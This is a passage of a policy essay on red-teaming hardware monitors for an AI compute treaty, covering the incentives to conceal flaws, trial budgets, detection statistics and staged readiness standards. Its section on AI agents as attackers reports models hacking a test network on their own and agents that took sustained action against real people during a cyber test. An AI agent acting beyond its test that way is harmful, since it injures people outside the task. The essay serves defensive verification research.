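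The intelligence and security agencies of the treaty parties most closely match the real opponent. Tom Milton argues that early development can and should happen in public, but that red teaming needs people with "nation-state-level offensive and defensive cybersecurity experience". Petrie and Aarne suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge whether an enclosure could stop an open attack by a state. However, these agencies have the most to gain from hiding any weakness they find.

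A joint international team would let both governments watch the same attack succeed or fail, so neither could easily dismiss the result as the other's propaganda. Milton wants international experiments of this kind in 2027. But a specialist who demonstrates a technique also teaches it to the rival state, which could then use it against military equipment unrelated to the treaty. Each state would therefore probably send competent people but tell them not to use their best methods.

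States could reduce that risk by practising alone first. Milton notes that Britain ran mock weapons inspections on its own sensitive sites around 1988 to 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without exposing secrets. A state could similarly rehearse a joint attack to learn what its visitors would see.

The best arrangement probably uses all five for different jobs. Most of the money should go to at least two commercial laboratories in different countries, with the treaty body as their client. A contest suits parts that are cheap enough to hand out, such as the chip that stores a monitor's keys. The joint team would be more useful for repeating successful attacks in front of both sides than for inventing new ones. Agencies should be free to attack everything, but the parties need to decide how to interpret it when an agency reports nothing.

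### When a state keeps a weakness to itself

Suppose an American agency finds a way to hide forbidden work from a monitor installed in both American and Chinese data centres. If the agency reports the flaw, the builders fix it on both sides. If it stays silent, the United States can use the flaw, but China may find it too.

Let G be what the state expects to gain by concealing the flaw and using it, L what it would lose if the rival used it, and q the chance that the rival finds it independently. Concealing the flaw is then worth G − qL more than reporting it. If the gain and the loss are equal, concealment is better for the state unless the rival is certain to find the flaw. If the loss is three times the gain, concealment is better only when q is below one in three. This leaves out the damage if someone exposes the concealment, which would make reporting more attractive.

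Governments already have to decide whether to report flaws their agencies discover or keep them for intelligence and other operations. The United States has a formal procedure for this, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

The problem is worse, and q in the formula falls to zero, if each state designs the monitors that go into the other's data centres. China could then keep quiet about a flaw in the American-designed monitors without exposing itself to the same attack, because American data centres would use different monitors, designed by China.

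If each state designs the monitors it uses to check the other, it has a good reason to test them honestly. The United States would rely on the American monitors to catch Chinese cheating, so an American agency that found a way for the chips' owner to fool them would want it fixed. For the same reason, the owner's agencies are the right ones to look for ways the monitor could steal secrets. With a shared design, each state would use the same device to check the other that the other uses to check it, so these incentives would conflict. To get candid work from agencies, a treaty should ask each to look for the flaws that would hurt its own country, and should avoid identical monitors on both sides where possible. That would require two sets of trials, and each side would have to check the other's design for back doors.

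Rewards have the most precedent of any remedy. DARPA and Raspberry Pi both paid for findings, and people reported them. A reward can persuade a freelancer or a small laboratory to report a flaw, though for a treaty device it would have to be large enough to compete with what a government would pay for the flaw. Rewards will have little effect on a state, since a government that values silence at $100 million would not give it up for $1 million.

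Parallel teams from rival states discourage hiding flaws by raising q. If the American team knows that an equally good Chinese team is attacking the same device, it has to expect the Chinese team to report any flaw it hides. The American team would then lose the advantage of keeping the flaw secret and have to explain why it missed it. The precedents are only partial. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured the same explosions with their own methods, but neither side was attacking the equipment. The IAEA has each device reviewed through the support programme of a state other than the one that developed it, but the two states need not be rivals.

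Two lists also allow a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both teams missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team reports eight weaknesses, the other reports six, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. The teams have found ten between them, so about two remain. The estimate assumes the teams work independently and all weaknesses are equally hard to find. In practice both teams will find the easy ones, which makes the estimated total too low.

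The estimate also does not reveal deliberate concealment. If the first team hides a weakness that only it has found, the estimated total falls to 10.5 and the hardware looks slightly better. Parallel teams deter a state from hiding weaknesses its rival is likely to find, but a state that finds a very unusual one can still hide it.

Planted flaws could help test whether attackers report everything they find. The graded fakes in Field Test 34 and the unimproved vehicles in HACMS are precedents for using known weaknesses to measure skill. None of the cases used them to test honesty, but the method extends naturally to that. Suppose an agency finds one genuine serious weakness and four that a referee planted. If it can't tell them apart and withholds one at random, it will withhold one the referee already knows about four times out of five.

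A referee can plant flaws in a device to test whether a government agency reports everything it finds. An agency that leaves out a planted flaw can always say it missed it, so a single omission proves little, though a run of omissions across several devices would be harder to explain. Planting flaws also conflicts with giving attackers the full design, because they can compare the unit with the drawings and see what the referee has changed. The referee would have to alter the drawings as well, and that won't fool a state that helped to draw them. Planted flaws are therefore more useful for testing how carefully laboratories search than whether governments report honestly.

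Under escrow, each team would deposit sealed reports with a neutral body on fixed dates, before seeing the other team's reports. The neutral body would open them together. This would stop a team from copying its rival's list, and a builder or sponsor from suppressing a report after reading it. The nearest precedent is security researchers' practice of telling the maker privately and publishing later, as Roche did. But none of the cases had an escrow between governments, and an escrow cannot make a state deposit something it wants to hide.

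None of these remedies can force an agency to be candid. The parties can trust an attack it demonstrates, because anyone can check that the attack works, but they should give no weight to its silence, however skilled its staff are. The case for relying on the hardware therefore has to rest on tests by attackers who gain by reporting flaws, and the sponsor has to give them enough money and access to find any flaws an agency might be hiding.

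### Full designs and spare units

Much of a state's advantage as an attacker comes from rehearsing in secret on replicas. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that a state attacking a real installation would still have to get past every layer of protection at once, on every attempt.

A trial should let the attackers rehearse, as a real opponent would. They should get the complete design, the source code and enough units to break, and they should be able to practise without anyone counting their failures. They should then try the attack on a complete, guarded installation, where a failure counts as getting caught.

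The red team could get as many monitors as a cheating owner could lose without arousing suspicion. If the owner of a 100,000-chip data centre could write off the monitors on 1% of its 12,500 servers as faulty, it would have 125 to take apart. A red team with five would run out long before a state did. Monitors without AI chips attached should be fairly cheap, and four complete servers for the final attempts would add about $960,000, at eight chips per server and $30,000 a chip.

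Red teams must also have physical access to the hardware. In 2025, researchers with physical access and cheap equipment defeated attestation on widely used server processors. The vendors had excluded physical attacks from their threat models. Intel replied in its security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the research did not change its earlier position that such attacks were out of scope. AMD took the same view, according to SecurityWeek, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix.

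That reply is defensible for the vendors' usual customers, who trust whoever guards the building, but not for a treaty. Lucid's check on which model is loaded also depends on attestation by processors and AI chips, so its red team needs permission to attack those parts physically, whatever their makers promise. The sponsor of any trial has to write its own threat model, because the product's documentation may exclude the attacks that matter.

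To address this kind of weakness, the system overview requires cameras, sensors or vetted guards to continuously monitor who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. According to the overview, seals and signing keys alone are not expected to stop a highly capable opponent in the near future. If a treaty adopts this approach, the attackers should have to get past the guards too, and some attackers should pose as technicians.

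Giving the red team full access increases the risk of a leak. A published weakness could help criminals steal AI models, or help a third country that had bought the same monitors. This is a serious reason to publish findings carefully, but a weak reason to limit the red team's access. The rival state will probably have the designs already, so hiding them from the red team would hinder the defenders more than real attackers.

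The sponsor can give attackers information that it withholds from the public. It could announce at once that a device had failed and how much effort the attack took, give both governments the full report, and publish the method once the repair was installed or a fixed deadline had passed. The deadline would prevent a builder with no repair to offer from keeping the method secret indefinitely. Some devices might still be vulnerable when the deadline forced publication, and the parties would have to disconnect them or inspect them more often.

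Both governments would learn about each flaw before it was repaired, and either could try to exploit it in the meantime, but each would at least know that the other knew. Extra inspections during that period would be better than letting only one government know about the flaw.

### A budget based on the cheat's gain

Longview Philanthropy doubted that any mechanism could stop a state from tampering openly, and saw covert cheats as the best target for technical defences. Hardware can deter covert cheats without being invulnerable, as long as it makes tampering less attractive than the alternatives. One alternative is to buy more chips and hide them elsewhere, which suggests using the cost of doing so to set the red team's budget.

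Suppose a state wants to use 10,000 of its 100,000 monitored chips for forbidden work. At $30,000 each, buying the same number for a secret site would cost $300 million, not counting the building and electricity. An attack on the monitors that worked reliably would therefore be worth roughly $300 million to the state.

The state doesn't know at the start whether such an attack exists, so it should be willing to spend only part of that sum on the search. If it estimates its chance of success at one in ten, the search is worth up to $30 million, and at one in three, up to $100 million. A trial's sponsor can search as thoroughly for less money, because the builder's engineers will answer questions and supply units with known keys. The chip price in this table comes from a source, and the other inputs are assumptions.

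| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a reliable attack | $300 million | $300 million |
| State's estimate of its chance of finding one | 10% | 33% |
| Most it would spend on the search | $30 million | $100 million |
| Saving from the builder's help | Two-thirds | Half |
| Budget for the trial | $10 million | $50 million |

The low figure would pay for 400 months of expert work at $25,000 a month, or about 17 people for two years. The high figure would pay for about 83 people over the same period. Spending on equipment and samples would reduce both headcounts.

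Most of the earlier cases cost far less. At the same rate, attack testing of a new smartcard chip costs about $75,000 in labour, close to the $80,000 that Raspberry Pi paid in prizes. The 13,000 hours in FETT would have cost about $2 million. Only Field Test 34 reaches the range, because its 43 person-years would cost about $13 million today, but that includes planning the exercise and analysing the results.

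The range is also large compared with the money now available. Even the low figure equals the most that Longview expected to award in its whole call. Petrie and Aarne expect developing FlexHEG to take $10 million to $100 million, so a proper trial might cost about as much as developing the device. That ratio would be odd for a commercial product, but the cost of the monitored AI hardware matters too. According to the system overview, political acceptance will probably depend on keeping the cost of the added hardware below 10% of the cost of the AI hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. Ten data centres with 100,000 chips each would contain $30 billion of AI chips, and $50 million is less than 0.2% of that.

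The weakest assumption is the value of a successful attack. The risk that a secret site might be discovered would make fooling the monitors worth more than the price of the chips. A government might also believe a secret AI model would give it a lasting military advantage worth tens of billions of dollars. If the gain were 100 times larger, the trial budget would also be 100 times larger, or $1 billion to $5 billion, and nobody is going to spend that much on a red team.

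For gains of that size, the treaty has to depend more on punishment. According to the system overview, deterring a covert cheat requires that the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceed the expected gain. With a 50% chance of detection, a $300 million gain needs a penalty of more than $600 million, and a $30 billion gain needs one of more than $60 billion. A red team can help estimate the chance of detection, but not whether a government's rivals would impose the penalty.

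The supply of engineers may be a tighter limit than money. If only about 15 engineers work full-time on this hardware, even the low budget would pay for more attackers than there are builders. A sponsor would probably do better to start with a few laboratories and expand the work as they learn the problem than to spend the whole budget in the first year.

### AI agents as attackers

AI models can now do part of this work without people. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on three OpenAI models that tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. The network had stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

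*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. One month of a human expert's work, at $25,000, costs as much as about 150 typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs.

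The test described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching and responding. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no login credentials. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. However, the models had no internet access, and the institute described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

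The models in this test had extra access, no safeguards and no active defenders to evade. The extra access makes the result less impressive as a break-in, but it is realistic for verification hardware, because a prover owns the building and would start with even more. Switching off the safeguards is also realistic, since a state can train its own model without them. The lack of active defenders is the more important limit. A covert cheat has to get in without being noticed, and the test did not measure whether the models could do that.

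A red team should therefore use AI agents on all the code, including firmware, attestation software, update procedures and the programs that compare logs with declarations. At the median price, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs, but copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so they would find less than 6,000 independent attackers would. A thousand failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol would have been poor evidence that Zero Energy could withstand that model's successors. The red team would learn more by trying several models and repeating the attack whenever a much better one appears.

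Irregular, a company that assesses the security risks of AI models, has tested such models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, but none in the top category, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%, and also no Elite challenges. The most difficult targets may still need human specialists, although these figures don't include GPT-6.2 Astra.

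AI agents can do only part of the laboratory work on physical devices. They can read the circuit diagrams, suggest where to aim a laser and look for patterns in thousands of measurements, but a person still has to open the enclosure, prepare the chip and replace the samples that the experiments destroy. Ledger's attack on the repaired RP2350 used equipment that cost about $250,000, and cheaper software does not lower that price. Agents could shorten a project like Roche's if much of the time went on analysing signals. Neither AI test measured how much time agents would save in a hardware laboratory.

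Cheaper software attacks do not reduce the budget the trial needs, because that budget depends on what cheating is worth to a state, and the state can buy the same AI agents. The sponsor should expect more searching for the same money and move some of the human effort from software attacks to laboratory work.

AI agents bring a risk that human attackers mostly don't. If the red team uses a model that runs on a company's servers, the company may be able to see every weakness the model finds. Neither China nor the United States would want a company from the other country to have that list, so each team needs models that run on machines it controls.

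The other risk is that agents attack something outside the trial. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during one of the institute's cyber tests. The institute paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of its work around the start of October after tightening control of internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designed the tests. A cluster with real users, like Lucid's, is a bad place to release such agents. They should attack a disconnected copy first, and a person should then decide which of their attacks to try on the live machines.

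## What level of survival would count as ready

Skilled attackers with the full design and plenty of spare units will probably break something. When they report, the sponsor has to decide whether the device is still secure enough for a treaty, and the parties should have agreed beforehand how to make that decision.

### Four possible standards

The parties could require that nobody breaks the device, or that every successful attack costs more than a certain amount. They could instead require that inspectors would notice a certain share of attacks, or that the builder repairs every serious flaw and a new team then finds no others. The choice matters because the same device can pass one of these standards and fail another.

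| Standard | Would accept | Would reject |
|---|---|---|
| No successful attack | A device that nobody tried hard to break | An enclosure that one team opened after two years, leaving obvious marks |
| Minimum cost per attack | A device that costs $300,000 to defeat, even if the attack leaves no trace | A device that costs $1,000 to defeat, even if inspectors would always notice |
| Minimum chance of detection | A box that anyone can drill open, if inspectors reliably find the hole | A box that costs $1 million to open, if nobody can tell afterwards |
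| Repair and a fresh trial | A device that had five serious flaws, once the builder has fixed them and a new team has failed | A device with a serious flaw that nobody can repair, even if inspectors would catch anyone who used it |

A rule that no attack may succeed is the easiest to explain to a legislature, but it makes a device more likely to pass if its trial is weak. The RP2350 would have passed after the first month of its contest, when it had at least five exploitable weaknesses. Johnston and Garcia believe that every security device has vulnerabilities. If they are right, a device could pass only if its trial wasn't thorough enough.

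A minimum cost of attack is more useful because the parties can base it on the price of buying chips for a secret site instead. Eight chips, enough for one server, cost $240,000, so defeating the monitor on a server should cost at least that much. This minimum should apply to the cost of repeating the attack, because the cost of finding it is spread across every server the state alters. A $30 million search adds only $24,000 per server if the state alters 1,250 servers. Few devices would meet this standard. Ledger's attack on the repaired RP2350 needed about $250,000 of equipment, but an attacker can reuse that equipment on other chips.

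The IAEA already plans nuclear inspections around a minimum chance of detection. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Planners can then set a minimum probability of detecting the loss of that amount within a given time. The time depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, which is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. The probability need not be close to 100%. In the glossary's example of a fuel inspection, inspectors count the items and have a 50% chance of finding gross defects.

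An AI treaty would similarly need an amount, a probability and a deadline. The amount might be 7.2 million chip-hours, which is 10,000 chips working for 30 days. The IAEA plans for a state taking nuclear material all at once or a little at a time. A state cheating on an AI treaty could likewise reach the same total with 1,000 chips over ten months, which would be much harder to spot with power readings that have a 10% error, the most that Lucid's target allows.

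Engineers cannot settle these numbers alone. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert. That year's treaty left out underground tests. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, expects a similar contest over AI, in which opponents of an agreement present every imaginable evasion as proof that verification cannot work. Setting the numbers before a trial would make that argument harder to make.

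The parties should insist that every repair be followed by a fresh trial, but this works better as a procedure than as a standard for readiness. It ends when a new team fails to break the device, and someone still has to decide how much the team's failure proves.

### What failed attacks prove

Assume that every team has the same chance, p, of breaking the device and that the teams work independently. The chance that all n teams fail is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make such a result less than 5% likely. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound:

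p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Teams that all failed | Upper bound on one team's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even after ten good teams have failed to defeat the hardware, the next one could still have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding. The true chance may be far lower, but the failures alone do not show that.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial finds no side effects. With more than about 30 patients, they can use the rule of three, which estimates the upper bound on the side-effect rate as 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask also how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Time matters as much for a red team. Ten failed attacks give a bound of 26% whether the teams had a weekend or a year, but the bound from a weekend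 trial applies only to what another team could do in a weekend.

A sponsor can also make the result look better by choosing a lower confidence level. The formula is easy to adapt to other confidence levels, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains for medical trials. At 80% confidence, ten failures give a bound of only 15%. The parties should fix the confidence level along with the rest of the standard.

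The assumption that teams work independently is usually too optimistic. If ten teams use only three different methods between them, their failures may provide little more evidence than three independent failures, which would raise the bound from 26% to about 63%. The flaw in Infineon's chips was present during all of the 80 or so evaluations that missed it. Those evaluations would have given a bound of 3.7% if they had been independent, but they were not. Repeated runs of one AI model are probably even less independent.

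The assumption that teams are equally able is a bigger problem when the opponent is a state, because its specialists may know techniques that no contestant knows. Even if its specialists are no better, a state can hire more teams. After n teams have failed, the upper bound on the chance of success for a state with m similar teams is 1 − 0.05^(m/n). If 30 teams have failed, a state with ten teams could have up to a 63% chance of success, and a state with 30 could have up to 95%. To lower the bound for ten teams to 5%, about 584 teams would have to fail in the trial.

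No sponsor can afford that, so failed attacks alone cannot show that a device will withstand an attack by a state. Audits and formal proofs can help because the evidence they give that an attack is difficult does not depend on how many people have tried it. The parties should still plan for the possibility that a state will get in.

### Deterring a covert cheat

Even if a state can break the device, the risk of getting caught may still deter it. Let p now be the chance that it gets caught, C the penalty and G the expected gain. The deterrence condition is then

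p × C > G

The idea comes from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010), a cryptography paper about two parties who want to calculate something together without revealing their data to each other. They call the minimum chance of detecting cheating the "deterrence factor". Their protocols do not guarantee that cheating will fail, so a cheater who escapes detection may learn the other party's secrets.

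In return, the protection takes much less computation. In one method, one party sends several scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens all but one to check them. At the suggested settings, three copies give at least a 50% chance of catching a cheat, and ten give about 90%. Verification hardware allows a similar trade-off, since random inspections cost much less than an enclosure that nobody can open.

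Deterrence depends partly on whether a cheat who gets caught can keep what it gained. Aumann and Lindell compare this to bank robbery, where the deterrent is weaker if a robber who gets caught may keep the money. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses arms control on the assumption that a cheat gains only if it goes undetected. The condition then becomes p × C > (1 − p) × G. If the gain is worth $300 million and getting caught costs $600 million, the chance of detection has to exceed 33%, or 50% if the cheat keeps the gain either way.

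Under an AI treaty, verifiers will probably need to detect a forbidden training run before it finishes, because a state can copy a finished model in hours and hide the copy. Daley writes that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A trial should therefore record how long detection took and count any detection after the deadline as a miss.

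The penalty for getting caught also depends on whether others believe the accusation. In Aumann and Lindell's basic model, a party that detects cheating cannot prove it to outsiders. *Calling Out Cheaters* proposes adding a certificate that the party can publish to persuade them. For AI chips, inspectors in a trial could present their evidence to a panel that does not know which accusations are true. If the panel cannot tell true accusations from false ones, a real cheater could probably avoid the penalty by denying the accusation.

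### One thousand altered devices

The earlier calculation for seals also applies to monitors. If a state alters 1,000 monitors and each alteration has an independent 1% chance of being detected, the chance that inspectors find none is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A weak device can therefore strongly deter tampering if the state would have to alter many copies.

The 1% has to include the chance that an inspector examines the device. If inspectors examine only 100 of a site's 12,500 servers, about eight of those 100 will have altered monitors. If they have a 1% chance of noticing each alteration, they have less than an 8% chance of catching the cheat.

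That assurance disappears if the state has a method that leaves no trace on any device. Suppose the red team's sponsor thinks there is a 10% chance that the state has such a method. The overall chance of detection is then about 90%, and it hardly rises if the state alters more servers.

Even that 90% average is misleading, because it would deter only a state that had to cheat without testing its method first. A state can practise on replicas and have its own experts look for marks. If they find none, it can be fairly confident that it won't get caught, and if they find some, it can wait and try something else.

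A red team should spend much of its time looking for one attack that works everywhere without leaving a trace, such as a stolen signing key or a flaw in the update process. Finding a tenth way to open an enclosure is much less useful if all ten leave scratches. Using monitors from different suppliers would also help, because a method that leaves no trace on one design might leave one on another.

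### How the purpose changes the standard

In a short section titled "How Secure is Secure Enough?", Petrie and Aarne argue that FlexHEG should make circumvention cost more than it is worth "for most actors in most circumstances", but need not resist every attack. This standard is sensible for regulating companies but too loose for a treaty between two AI powers, because one of those powers could be the exception.

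They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that raised the cost of secret violations through impromptu inspections. It is a poor example, because the convention still has no standing international verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Their general point about costs and benefits is still right, and it leads to very different standards for different uses.

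A thief who wants a copy of a model may need to compromise only one device. A 1% chance of detection per device works well when an attacker has to compromise 1,000 servers, but this thief would face only a 1% chance of being caught. If the model is worth $300 million to the thief, getting caught would have to cost more than $30 billion to deter the theft. Hardware that protects models therefore has to be very hard to break even once, and the better standard for it is a minimum cost per attack, based on the value of the model rather than the price of the chips.

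Evading a limit on computing may require thousands of devices. In that case, requiring a minimum chance of detection makes more sense, provided the red team has found no attack that works on every device without leaving evidence.

Resisting open defiance is harder still. A state that has renounced the treaty does not care whether inspectors notice the damage, so what matters is how quickly it could get its chips working without the monitors. If 1,000 crews could each free one server a day, they would finish a 100,000-chip site in less than two weeks. A reasonable standard might be that the state could recover no more than 10% of the chips within six months, because the rest would disable themselves or take too long to repair. A device that only records tampering would fail this test even if its seals were perfect.

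Petrie and Aarne also expect the number of people involved to depend on who is cheating and how openly. A company cheating a domestic regulator would probably use a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. A state could use hundreds of specialists if it cheated secretly and thousands if it cheated openly. A trial with five attackers might fairly imitate the company but would be far too small to imitate a state.

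### False alarms

A detection standard needs a limit on false alarms, because a device that always raises an alarm has a 100% chance of detecting tampering. False alarms also undermine the calculation for 1,000 altered devices. Suppose each of the 12,500 monitors at an honest site has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm during the year. Inspectors would expect about 125 alarms. If tampering added another 1% chance on 1,000 devices, they would expect about 135. The total ordinarily varies by about 11 from year to year, so the ten extra alarms would be hard to distinguish from chance.

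Inspectors could still catch the cheat if they could tell which alarms were real, but the owner would have to let them investigate each one thoroughly. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that both sides agree beforehand on steps for disclosing more and more information until they can attribute an alarm to an error or to cheating. A trial should include these steps, since they may reveal the owner's secrets or take so long that the forbidden work is finished first.

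False alarms also make complying less attractive. In the earlier example, where a caught cheat loses its $300 million gain and pays a further $600 million, the chance of detection had to exceed 33% to deter cheating. Suppose a state that complies still has a 50% chance of a false accusation that costs it $300 million. On Avenhaus's reasoning, the chance of detection would then have to exceed 50%, because the state may suffer even if it complies.

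Avenhaus also shows that false alarms give the inspector a reason to stop inspecting a state that always complies, since every alarm would be false. The state would then do better to cheat. He proposes that the inspector commit publicly to inspecting every time, at an announced false-alarm rate. The rate should be just high enough to make cheating unattractive, because a test with fewer false alarms usually misses more violations.

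Both sides should want a low limit on the false alarm rate. Avenhaus and Canty note in *Inspector Leadership* that avoiding false alarms is in the interest of both the inspector and the inspected party. They also write that states comply in the vast majority of cases, so most alarms under a real treaty could easily be false. The verifier may be tempted to accept a high rate because more alarms would give it more excuses to visit the other side's data centres. This is another reason to set the limit before installation.

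### Credit for other safeguards

The hardware does not have to catch every cheat by itself. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that states could get around the hardware layers until research has advanced substantially.

If the hardware has a 50% chance of catching a particular scheme and a whistleblower has an independent 30% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 65%. That might deter a cheat even if the hardware alone would not. Rejecting the hardware because it fell short of 65% on its own would be wasteful.

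The credit given for possible whistleblowers should depend on how many people know about the attack. Suppose each of them has an independent 0.5% chance of revealing it. An attack known to 200 people then has about a 63% chance of exposure, but one known to 20 has only about a 10% chance. A red team should therefore report how many people each attack would need and how many of them would have to understand its purpose. If two technicians could hide an attack inside a routine repair, the assessment should give almost no credit for whistleblowers.

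Nobody can measure the 0.5% in a laboratory. A loyal or frightened workforce could make it much lower, and the chances are probably not independent if everyone involved belongs to the same security service. It would be prudent to publish the hardware's result with and without this credit, so governments can see how much of their confidence depends on a guess.

The parties also have to keep any safeguard that counted toward the hardware's pass. If inspectors visit every month during the trial and a government later cuts the visits to one a year, the pass no longer applies. This could easily happen, since saving money on inspections is one of the main reasons to install the hardware.

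### Objections to relying on a pass

Eurosmart's complaint about checklists also applies to trials, because builders will concentrate on the attacks they expect testers to try. The sponsor can reduce this problem by keeping the test plan from the builder, as Lucid has agreed to do, and by using different attackers in each round. It can also set aside part of the budget for attacks that are not in any catalogue. Some bias towards familiar attacks will remain, because people cannot deliberately search for something they have never imagined. The trial is still useful, because a state would also try the known attacks first, and a device that fails them is not ready.

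A pass could also create false confidence, because officials may remember that the hardware passed but forget the conditions. DARPA announced that its processors could thwart sophisticated attacks when at least six serious flaws still had no verified repair. Daley recommends that tests use threat models the parties have agreed on, disclose their funding, include independent replication and report confidence intervals. A panel that both sides trust could keep the attack methods secret while publishing its conclusions and their uncertainty.

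Those measures would help experts more than ministers. A more reliable remedy is for a pass to let the parties drop only certain inspections, and only for a limited time. An official who misunderstands the statistics would still have to keep to those limits. Refusing to hold trials would probably not prevent false confidence, because years of operation without a known failure could mislead governments just as easily.

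The last objection is that no public trial can match a state. The calculation for failed attacks supports this, since a trial would need many times the state's effort to put a low limit on the state's chance of success. But if the trial finds the attacks that are easy to discover, a state will have to work harder to find another, and then get it past the guards and inspectors. No trial can rule out that a state has a method nobody else knows about. The parties should therefore avoid any agreement under which one undetected breach of the hardware would be disastrous.

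### A staged standard with expiry dates

No group has proposed the standard below. It combines the practices and arguments described so far, and its numbers are illustrative. Under it, the parties would rely on the hardware more as the evidence improved.

| Stage | What the parties may do | What testers must first establish |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Install the devices and compare their readings with declarations | The devices work, and attackers playing a cheating verifier could not extract the owner's secrets |
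| Warning | Treat an alarm as grounds for an inspection, but keep all existing inspections | No more than one false alarm per 1,000 device-months, and no serious flaw without a repair or an inspection that covers it |
| Reliance | Replace a list of named inspections | At least a 90% chance of detecting 10,000 misused chips within 30 days, and a new team has attacked the repaired design |
| Enforcement | Use the devices to block forbidden work | A state acting openly could recover no more than 10% of its chips within six months |

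Attackers playing a cheating verifier come first because the owner's secrets are at risk as soon as the devices are in the building. Attackers playing a cheating prover can wait until the parties are observing, since nobody is relying on the readings yet.

The false-alarm limit is fairly easy to test. By the rule of three, 500 devices running for six months (3,000 device-months) without a false alarm would be enough. If there were a few false alarms, the test would have to run longer. At the limit, a site with 12,500 monitored servers would still have about three false alarms a week, which a resident team of inspectors could probably investigate.

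A 90% chance of detection is also practical to test, because the sponsor can stage the cheating. To show it with 95% confidence, inspectors would have to catch all of 29 staged violations, or 45 out of 46. The tests have to be blind, and inspectors should see plenty of honest work too. Catching 29 versions of the same trick would show only that inspectors can detect that trick. Showing the same result for each of five cheating methods would take 145 tests.

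The staged tests cannot include attacks that nobody in the trial has thought of, so the reliance stage needs a further rule. A device should not pass if a known attack leaves no trace and costs less than $240,000 per server to repeat, unless another safeguard has caught that attack in blind tests. This limit applies to hidden computing, and a device that also protects a valuable model would need a much higher limit.

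Each passing result should expire, and two years seems reasonable for enclosures and circuitry, since laboratory methods improve fairly slowly. Six months would be safer for software, because AI agents have become much better at attacking it within a single year. Renewal should include testing by new attackers, not just a review of the previous report.

Some events should end a pass early:

- someone demonstrates an attack that would have blocked it;
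- the builder changes the protected hardware or its firmware;
- someone breaks a component of the same design in another product;
- a party stops one of the inspections that the pass took into account.

The parties also need a rule for urgent repairs. If an attacker is already using a flaw, the parties should install the patch at once, because waiting for a test would leave the flaw open. The patched device should then return to the warning stage until a new team has tested it. Otherwise, builders would have an easy way to avoid retesting. Small changes outside the protected part could get a shorter review if an independent engineer confirms that they don't affect that part.

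A state might exploit the expiry dates by refusing to cooperate with a retest. An expired pass should therefore return the device to the warning stage instead of switching it off. The device would keep recording, and the inspections it had replaced would resume automatically, so a state that stalled would face more inspectors in its data centres. A state might also demand constant retesting to discredit the agreement, so states should be able to demand a retest outside the regular schedule only after one of the listed events.

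As of early December 2026, nobody has published results that would qualify an AI verification device for more than observation. Reliance looks achievable for some devices if the parties keep guards and random inspections in place. Enforcement looks much further away, because an openly defiant state could expel the guards, and the enclosures alone would probably not stop it.
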